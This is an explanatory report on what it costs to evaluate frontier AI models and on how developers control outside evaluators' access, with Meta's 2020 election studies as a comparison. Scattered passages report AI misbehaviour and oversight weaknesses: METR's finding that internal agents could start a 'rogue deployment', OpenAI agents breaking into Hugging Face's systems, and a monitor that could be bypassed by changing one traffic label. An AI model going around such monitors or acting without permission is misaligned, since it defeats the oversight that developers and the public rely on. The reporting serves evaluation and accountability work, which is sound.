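The three benchmark teams also published results unfavorable to their supporters. Cohere's research arm gave IrokoBench a grant, and one of the arm's researchers co-wrote the paper. The paper reports that Cohere's Command-R averaged 26% in the African languages, well below Google's smaller Gemma 2 27B. OpenAI and Google gave AfroBench credits, and Ojo and colleagues found that both companies' models did worse on average than older models trained for particular tasks.

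Without the credits, the teams would have had to find thousands of dollars more or test fewer closed models. In AfroBench, the gap between English and the African languages was about 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 37 for Gemma 2 27B, so a study of open-weight models alone would have been misleading about what the best models could do. The translated questions remain useful after the credits expire. AfroBench, for example, uses the other two benchmarks.

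The credits worked less well for keeping the results current. Adan and colleagues recommend that developers and cloud companies offer renewable access for several years. With that, Ojo and colleagues might have been able to test GPT-4.1 in all 64 languages.

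## How far a grant goes against the cost of a frontier evaluation

Running one of the newest models on long agent tasks can cost several times the $2,500 that the AfroBench team paid per closed model. A single run has cost more than twice OpenAI's maximum grant of $1,000.

### Published bills

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of what agent tests cost. For the leaderboard, known as HAL and run from Princeton University, the researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Testing one agent on eight HAL benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). On GAIA, which combines web searches with reasoning, one pass cost between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model and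 the agent software, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

Bills for newer models are often higher. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests most major models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Based on the figures in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index has 5,156 tasks and takes 6,252 runs per model, including 4,000 short-answer questions and about 1,550 agent tasks. The Decoder reported that running an earlier version of the index cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2, and later reported a cost of $9,940 for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests in between, so the increase isn't due only to the models.

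GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which shared first place on the index in September 2026, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Cached input costs $1 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra after a 90% discount (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026), and $0.25 on Fable 5.1 after Anthropic cut the price (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

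At these prices, $1,000 buys 20 million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model used 54.3 million output tokens on the current index at its highest effort setting, which would cost $2,715, excluding input tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 110 million output tokens for that model, which would cost $5,500.

Some evaluators publish the size of their tests but not the total cost. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, tests whether models can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. One run on a larger program took 19 days and cost $2,600. For the leaderboard, each model gets three attempts at each of 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. If each of the 90 attempts cost $251, testing one model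 would cost about $22,600.

METR runs about 1,000 attempts per model to measure how long a task AI agents can handle, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At $2 per attempt, the runs would cost about $2,000, and at $20, about $20,000. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for the cost data, METR said its headline numbers are meant to show a model's best performance regardless of cost, which makes a typical price hard to state. Government institutes don't appear to publish what their evaluations cost either.

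The table compares some of these tests with OpenAI's $1,000 limit and with $20,000, the original maximum for Anthropic's AI for Science program. It also includes PaperBench, which costs about $9,500 with OpenAI's older o1 model according to the Hugging Face article, and SWE-bench Multimodal, a software-repair test for which Shi and colleagues give the cost of one pass.

| Evaluation | Cost | What $1,000 covers | What $20,000 covers |
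|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight HAL benchmarks | About $800 (median) | One test | 25 tests |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, most expensive of three models | Over $2,200 | Less than half | Up to 9 passes |
| Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra at highest effort | $2,715 plus input | About a third at most | 7 tests at most |
| PaperBench, 20 papers, o1 | About $9,500 | About a tenth | 2 tests |
| Intelligence Index (older version), Claude Fable 5 | $9,940 | About a tenth | 2 tests |
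| MirrorCode leaderboard, 90 attempts | About $22,600 if each costs $251 | 3 attempts | 79 attempts |
| All of HAL, nine models | About $40,000 | 2.5% | Half |

### What the money can detect

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model succeeds at a certain kind of task. The tasks are independent of each other, the model tries each one once, and its true success rate is near 50%. The 95% margin of error is then

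margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / number of runs)

A run might cost $2, which is close to HAL's average, or $20. The Decoder reported that tasks on AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects with thousands of files, cost $17.79 each for Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 for Claude Fable 5.

| Grant | Cost per run | Runs | Margin for one model | Margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
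| $1,000 | $2 | 500 | ±4.4 points | ±8.8 points |
| $1,000 | $20 | 50 | ±14 points | ±28 points |
| $20,000 | $2 | 10,000 | ±1 point | ±2 points |
| $20,000 | $20 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±6.2 points |

In the last column, the evaluator splits the same budget equally between two models. This doubles the margin, because each model gets half as many runs and both scores are uncertain. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so 20 times the budget narrows it by a factor of about 4.5.

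If a developer reports a success rate of 60% and the true rate is 50%, an evaluator with 500 runs would almost certainly find a statistically significant gap, but one with 50 runs would have only about a 30% chance. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a gap has to be about 6 percentage points with 500 runs and 20 with 50.

Comparing two models takes more money. At $2 a run, a $1,000 grant pays for 250 runs of each model, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 12.5 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. If those are the true rates, an evaluator with this grant could show that Astra beats Sol, but probably not that it beats Fable 5.1. At $20 a run, the evaluator probably couldn't show either.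 Giving both models the same tasks makes somewhat smaller gaps detectable, since some tasks are easy or hard for both.

An evaluator with a larger grant may run out of tasks before running out of money. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and AA-Briefcase has 91, so even at $20 a run, most of $20,000 would go on repeats. Repeats reduce the margin of error less than new tasks do. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has this pattern, with a 50% success rate on the mixed tasks. Five runs on each of 100 tasks cost the same as one run on each of 500, but give a margin of ±8.4 points instead of ±4.4, and more repeats can't bring it below ±8. If the evaluator wants to measure performance only on those 100 tasks, not on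 similar ones, five runs on each give a margin of about ±2.5 points.

Safety tests that look for rare failures need more runs. If a model does something harmful in 5% of runs, 50 runs have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. If it happens once in 1,000 runs, 500 runs have only a 39% chance. When 500 runs turn up nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

### Studies that fit in a small grant

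Short-answer tests are usually affordable. If a model writes 3,300 tokens per question, most of them hidden reasoning, each answer costs about 17 cents at $50 per million tokens. Leaving aside input and scoring costs, a $1,000 grant pays for about 6,000 answers, enough for a margin of error of ±1.3 percentage points. But the cost depends heavily on how long the model reasons. At 30,000 tokens per question, the same grant pays for fewer than 700 answers.

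A small audit can also be worth doing. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous advice on a particular medicine might need only a few hundred prompts, because they have to show that the problem exists, not measure exactly how common it is. Pilots are cheaper still, since 50 runs at $2 each cost $100.

A grant covers more evaluation tasks when the models are cheaper. In September, Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per index task of $0.18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.25 for the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Claude Fable 5.1. The cheaper models scored 38 and 42 on the index, and the expensive ones both scored 53. A chart on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash at about $0.03 per task.

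A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5 is in a cheaper tier than Opus 4.8 but costs more per index task without its promotional discount, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). It used about 40% more output tokens per task than the previous Sonnet.

### Studies that don't fit

Long agent tasks are mostly too expensive for a $1,000 grant and difficult to run on a $20,000 one. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, and the Hugging Face article estimates about $5,500 for one pass with o1-preview. About half of that is GPU time, which API credits don't cover. METR (2026) spent more than $10,000 on runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and the experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient because the agents had constant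 access to four GPU servers. It also had to rerun the final versions to check them, and found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, which an evaluator without the money for extra runs might have published as real.

According to the Hugging Face article, eight runs per task would raise the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

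Retesting at every release is another expense a one-time grant doesn't cover. METR added results for seven more models between February and early May 2026, and its page lists three recent models it hadn't measured. Seven rounds of 1,000 runs would cost $14,000 at $2 a run and $140,000 at $20. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and replaced it less than three months later. OpenAI's credit program has quarterly reviews and no top-ups, so a recipient could easily still be waiting for the next grant when the next model arrives.

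Falling prices may not make grants large enough for frontier evaluations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen, but the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or increased, partly because models had become larger. A grant that is too small to evaluate today's strongest model will probably be too small for next year's, although by then it would buy a much better test of today's.

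### Ways to stretch a budget

**Smaller test sets** save the most computing on short-answer questions. The Hugging Face article describes research that cut the computing for one large set of tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the reported saving is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. It comes from running only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail show little difference between them. This requires results from earlier agents, which a new benchmark doesn't have.

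The smaller set also preserves the ranking of models but not their scores. This method discards the hardest tasks, which are needed to find out whether a model can do a dangerous task at all. Cutting can also change what a benchmark tests. For example, AfroBench-Lite dropped most of the full benchmark's languages.

Shi and colleagues save money within each run by predicting whether an agent will succeed and stopping early. In their tests, this used far fewer tokens and preserved success rates and rankings. The method suits leaderboards better than safety tests, because an evaluator who stops a run early can't see what the agent would have done later, such as deleting a file or lying about its work.

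**Batch discounts** apply when the evaluator sends many requests together and waits for the answers. *Cutting Benchmark Costs in 2026* (2026) puts the discount at about 50% and the wait at up to an hour. If each run originally cost $2 and the whole bill fell by half, $1,000 would buy 1,000 runs instead of 500, and the margin of error would shrink from ±4.4 points to ±3.1. For short-answer tests, the only drawback is the wait. Agents benefit much less because each step depends on the previous result. A run of 40 steps could take 40 hours if each step waited an hour.

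**Lower effort settings** save money because the model reasons less. On the current Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at the highest setting with 54.3 million output tokens, 55 at "high" with 25.6 million, and 43 at "low" with 10.3 million. Dropping from the highest setting to "high" cuts the output bill from $2,715 to $1,280 and lowers the score by two points. Claude Fable 5.1 even scores one point less at its highest setting than at the next one down, and Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons.

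The lowest settings are riskier. METR (2026) notes that a score depends on spending, and that evaluators often report it at the point where more spending stops raising it. An evaluator who can't afford to reach that point measures what the model can do on a small budget. That is fine for a study of ordinary use, but it is a poor basis for saying that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, since an attacker may have more money than the evaluator.

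**Cheaper agent software** can save more than a discount. The Hugging Face article compares two entries on a HAL web-browsing test. Claude Sonnet 4 with one program solved 40% of the tasks for $1,577, and GPT-5 with another solved 42% for $171. The entries also use different models, so the software doesn't explain the whole cost gap. An evaluator who switches software to save money is also testing a different agent.

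**Shared results** cost the next researcher almost nothing to use. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs, about 2.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI publishes the model's answers, scoring and token counts for the benchmarks it runs itself. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) replays 58,197 records from HAL, instead of paying for new runs, to study how to choose a coding agent on a limited testing budget.

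Shared logs are limited to what the original runs covered, and they may not include the newest models. Researchers who reuse them also inherit any mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had paid a significant amount to run one of their customer-service agents before they discovered that it had been exposed to leaked test data and excluded it. Others can find an error like this by reading the logs, but they need new runs to replace the invalid results. The Hugging Face article recommends a common format for sharing results, so that groups don't all pay to establish the same baseline.

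**University accounts** offer more convenience than money. Oxford AI Competency Centre's *API Access* describes grants of up to $50 in OpenAI credits for six months. Review takes up to ten working days. At $2 a run, $50 buys 25 runs, which gives a margin of error of about ±20 points. The same amount could pay for about 300 short answers, enough to check that the software works. Larger projects pay for their own use. The university's account has enterprise agreements that make it safer for confidential data, but it doesn't cover other developers' models. Oxford has stopped maintaining the page and moved current information to its internal site, so the terms may have changed.

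### Choosing what to test

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing, access or expertise. The UK AI Security Institute summarizes it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to see whether anything is worth investigating further, and state the limitations in their report.

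The arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a hospital will reject an AI agent that completes fewer than 80% of its test tasks. If the agent's true rate is 50%, 50 runs at $20 each will almost certainly show that it falls below 80%, and the evaluator can stop there. If the true rate is 78%, even 500 runs won't settle the question, so the evaluator should either find more money or tell the hospital that the result is too close to call.

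Starting with a small test works less well when failures are rare, because the evaluator may find none and stop. Even 50 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. That may be acceptable for a harmless mistake, but for an agent that can move money or delete records, the evaluator would need a larger test to be reassured.

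## Free access for professional evaluators such as METR

Developers give a few specialist organizations much more than they give university researchers, through private agreements instead of a public program. These organizations get free tokens, access to unreleased models and sometimes a look at a company's internal data. The best-documented case is METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to assess whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its tests of the length of tasks agents can handle might cost $2,000 to $20,000 per model, but METR doesn't have to cover them with a $1,000 grant.

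### What METR accepts and refuses

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied tokens and access. METR doesn't give a dollar value for the tokens in its public account of its funding, so outsiders can't tell what it would cost to replace them.

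Donors pay for nearly everything else. They include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences; people at the trading firm Jane Street; and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

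METR could pay for its standard tests out of the $71 million. Even at $20 a run, its tests of seven models between February and May would have cost about 0.2% of that. Its research and engineering may use far more tokens than those tests. But METR can't buy access to models that aren't on sale, so it probably depends on developers more for permission to use those models than for free tokens.

In an undated fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. It still accepts free model access, which Barnes named as a second conflicting incentive, including the access that several companies gave METR for research unconnected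 to any evaluation.

### An evaluator the developer pays

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluations that a developer opts into, such as METR's, from those it commissions and pays for. Their example of the second kind is Anthropic's $1 billion partnership with Accenture.

A paid evaluator that writes a harsh report risks losing both revenue and access, while METR risks only access. But payment gives a consulting firm a reason to staff the work properly and continue it for years, whereas METR has to keep persuading donors. Kalkar and colleagues aren't satisfied with opt-in evaluation either. The developer sets the terms in both cases, and an evaluator who takes no money can still face limits on what it reports.

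Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, but the evaluation practice it is building with Anthropic may not have many at first, so that practice could depend on Anthropic financially. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it can't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation, which on a plain reading is operational dependence.

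### What four companies could keep out of a report

Companies used to require METR to submit certain evaluation reports for their approval. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and nonpublic information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make one highly robust.

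Each company could also redact nonpublic information about itself, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, even after reading METR's private report about it. Silent withdrawal is a more serious weakness than redaction, because readers can't know whether a fifth company read its report and withdrew.

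METR acknowledges that it offered these terms because it relies on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It objected to relatively few redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator would probably have wanted those most. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer disclosure standards.

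### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Later that year, METR got much deeper access to a single company, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR disclosed that it took no payment and that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

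METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

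When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report was more awkward for the company than the estimate itself, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named AI-accelerated development as his first concern in September. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated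 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the wording affects how close readers think Anthropic is to its own limits. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

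METR had been harsher in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, it objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size, question design and framing. Anthropic still gave METR access three months later. This is good evidence that evaluators don't automatically lose access when they criticize a developer, at least if they are as well known as METR.

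Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

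Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors, which anyone worried about the pace of AI should also want to avoid. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had moved many people toward shorter timelines, though they were relying on METR's reading of evidence they couldn't see.

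METR can test unreleased models, but the developer can then cut from the report most of what METR learned. University researchers who receive OpenAI credits don't have to show anyone a draft, but they can test only public models.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed. The conditions cover access, computing resources, time, freedom of analysis and transparency. Recent assessments show what can go wrong with each:

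- Access: In July and August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.
- Computing resources: An evaluator with access but few tokens can easily miss a rare failure. Free tokens solve this for METR, as long as the developer keeps supplying them.
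- Time: Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded results on extremely short schedules. OpenAI's plan for the Hugging Face investigation was two days on site, and it took six.
- Freedom of analysis: METR was free to disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. In the four-company pilot, it chose not to make some claims, though no company seems to have ordered this.
- Transparency: METR told readers that Anthropic's redactions covered most of the best evidence. In the pilot, it left smaller omissions unmarked.

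Evaluators wrote this standard, so it tells them what to ask for. A developer that finds the conditions too demanding can decline the evaluation.

The forum's 2026 conditions for evaluators who work inside a company were more specific about payment. As Charnock and colleagues summarize them, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should also avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on the outcome. These conditions don't rule out an ordinary fee, so METR's refusal to take any money is stricter. A partnership the size of Accenture's looks like a significant commercial tie.

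Free credits seem acceptable under these conditions if the developer gives them regardless of what the evaluator finds. But a developer could quietly renew credits only for evaluators whose reports it liked, which would make the credits a reward for favorable results. Evaluators who lost their credits would struggle to prove this had happened.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices with access much like an employee's. METR first did this in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found two problems that nobody could have found by sending prompts through the API. The system covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so anyone could route an agent's traffic around it by changing a single setting. A bug also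 left some agents' calls unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

In September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. Amodei promised ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI followed in November with METR and three other organizations. Neither company appears to have invited applications.

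The main dispute is over what evaluators may publish. Amodei proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings just because they are unfavorable. The commercial category is broad and would presumably cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, so the proposal protects an evaluator's conclusions better than the supporting evidence.

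| Assessment | What the company could withhold | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February–March 2026 | Any nonpublic information about itself, or everything, by leaving | Only those METR judged highly relevant |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July–August 2026 | Any nonpublic information beyond the agreed description of the engagement | How significant they were |
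| Anthropic's research speed, August–October 2026 | Any nonpublic information | That they covered most of the best evidence, with a table |

Charnock and colleagues want narrower redaction rights, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a guarantee that developers can't block publication. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer suppress the findings as long as the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of the visit. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but announcing a visit without its findings could reassure the public without good reason. Kalkar and colleagues think tensions over publication already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluations.

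Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, six weeks before the Anthropic assessment came out. She argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because other accountants agree on how to read them. AI evaluators don't have that agreement yet, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

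### Why developers choose a few partners

Developers' published safety policies leave the choice of outside evaluators to the developers. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as working with third parties "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that its members use outside assessments where appropriate to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement their own expertise. An Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028, but for now a developer can usually decide that an assessment isn't appropriate.

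Developers justify a short list of evaluators partly by the need for secrecy. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show everything relevant to a few evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators working on site may also come across secrets by accident, so the developer has to vet and supervise them and limit what they take away, which would be a lot of work for fifty university groups.

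METR uses six levels of confidentiality for this kind of work (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive, but every additional partner gives attackers another target.

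The other reason to give professional evaluators free access is their expertise. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to assess frontier models and how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific technical knowledge of the company's systems.

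That requirement is hard for newcomers to meet, because the main way to learn a company's systems is to be given access to them. Money is also a barrier. Barnes writes that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, and few new groups could raise $71 million to do it. METR was recently a newcomer itself, becoming a standalone nonprofit only in late 2023. The list of partners is growing, but developers choose whom to add. Kalkar and colleagues object that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that it focuses too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday ones, such as how a model screens job applicants.

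It is also harder to keep evaluators independent when the field is small. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they take a job at a company they assessed, as other industries do. Rotation works only if there are enough qualified evaluators to take over, and long waiting periods make it harder to recruit them.

The security argument applies to unreleased models and internal data. A university group that wants $20,000 in credits to test a public model would see only what paying customers see, so security can't explain why OpenAI's program would give it only $1,000.

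## Whether a company's permission changes the research

OpenAI doesn't ask to see drafts from the researchers who use its credits, and the teams behind the African language benchmarks published results that reflected badly on their supporters. But a company that controls access can affect a study before anyone writes a draft. This can happen in four ways:

- The company chooses which questions to accept, either by judging proposals or by picking researchers whose interests it already knows.
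- It chooses which data or models to release, and in what form.
- It limits what researchers may publish, for instance through redactions or a review right, which lets it read a study before publication and ask for changes on stated grounds.
- Researchers avoid a topic or soften a claim because they fear losing access, although nobody has asked them to.

A contract usually states any limits on publication, and applicants know when their proposals fail, but researchers rarely write down that they dropped an idea because it might annoy a company. For example, it is hard to know how many studies, if any, Anthropic's refusal to exempt red-teamers from its usage policy has stopped.

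The most closely watched case comes from social media research, where academics depend on companies for data, much as evaluators depend on developers for access to closed models.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020, Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and, according to Tech Policy Press, selected 15 more researchers. The team ran experiments on users who had consented. Some stopped using their accounts, some saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order, and some saw no reshared posts. The team then surveyed them to find out whether their political attitudes had changed.

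The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* reported that adjusting the algorithm changed what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but did not shift their political attitudes.

The academics had taken precautions. Meta paid for the study, but they accepted no money from the company, and Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that refusing it was "crucial to our independence". Every paper had an outside academic as its lead author, and the outside team had the final say on methods and interpretation. The team also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails and drafts.

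In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner said he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but didn't want other projects to copy the arrangement. He concluded that the research was independent, but that it was "independence by permission". Meta, by contrast, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence throughout.

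Meta's influence was strongest over the questions and the data. It let the academics switch off existing features but not invent new ones, so they could test whether Facebook's current design did harm, but not whether a different design might reduce polarization. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from Tucker's research center, CSMaP, discusses a newer experiment that apparently did not need a platform's permission. The researchers reranked posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents, and found that this changed how people felt about the other side. The result doesn't contradict the Meta studies, because the experiment tested a different change at a different time, but the experiment is close to the kind of test Meta had ruled out.

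Because the academics refused to take money, they depended more on Meta for data. Researchers who want a platform's raw data often become temporary employees, which this team refused to do. Meta's staff therefore ran the analyses on the raw user data, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* notes. The academics checked the code and sometimes watched by screen share.

This caused at least one problem. A team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Michael Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

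Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There was also a practical reason for this order, since those experiments were the quickest to analyze, and the academics agreed. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the state of American politics. Michael Wagner expected some of the later papers to look worse for Meta, but at least one did not. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout.

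Meta had less control once the papers were ready. It could object on privacy or legal grounds, but it had said it could not restrict findings for being unfavorable. Kalkar and colleagues list the interpretation of results among the things AI developers largely control, and Meta tried to control it too. Its executive Nick Clegg wrote that the studies added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause polarization. Tech Policy Press reported that the academics and the journal *Science* disagreed with this account. Michael Wagner pointed out that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

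There is little sign that the academics held back for fear of losing access. Several were longtime critics of the company, and when Clegg planned to publish his statement before the papers, Stroud and Tucker objected so strongly that Meta delayed it. However, the researchers came from a group already connected with an earlier partnership, Social Science One, so critics who had never worked with Meta may have had less chance to take part.

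### The changes to the algorithm

While the academics were collecting data, Meta took "break glass" measures, changes to its algorithm intended to reduce polarization. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of the project, reports that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them. This omission raises the most serious doubt about the results.

The experiments compared the ordinary feed with an altered one, so if Meta had already made the ordinary feed calmer, the comparison could understate what the algorithm does in normal times. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, write that the academics who ran the experiments have acknowledged that the changes could have affected the results. A rule against suppressing unfavorable findings would not have prevented this problem, because the academics could already publish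 whatever they found. Meta could still change the product they were measuring during the experiment.

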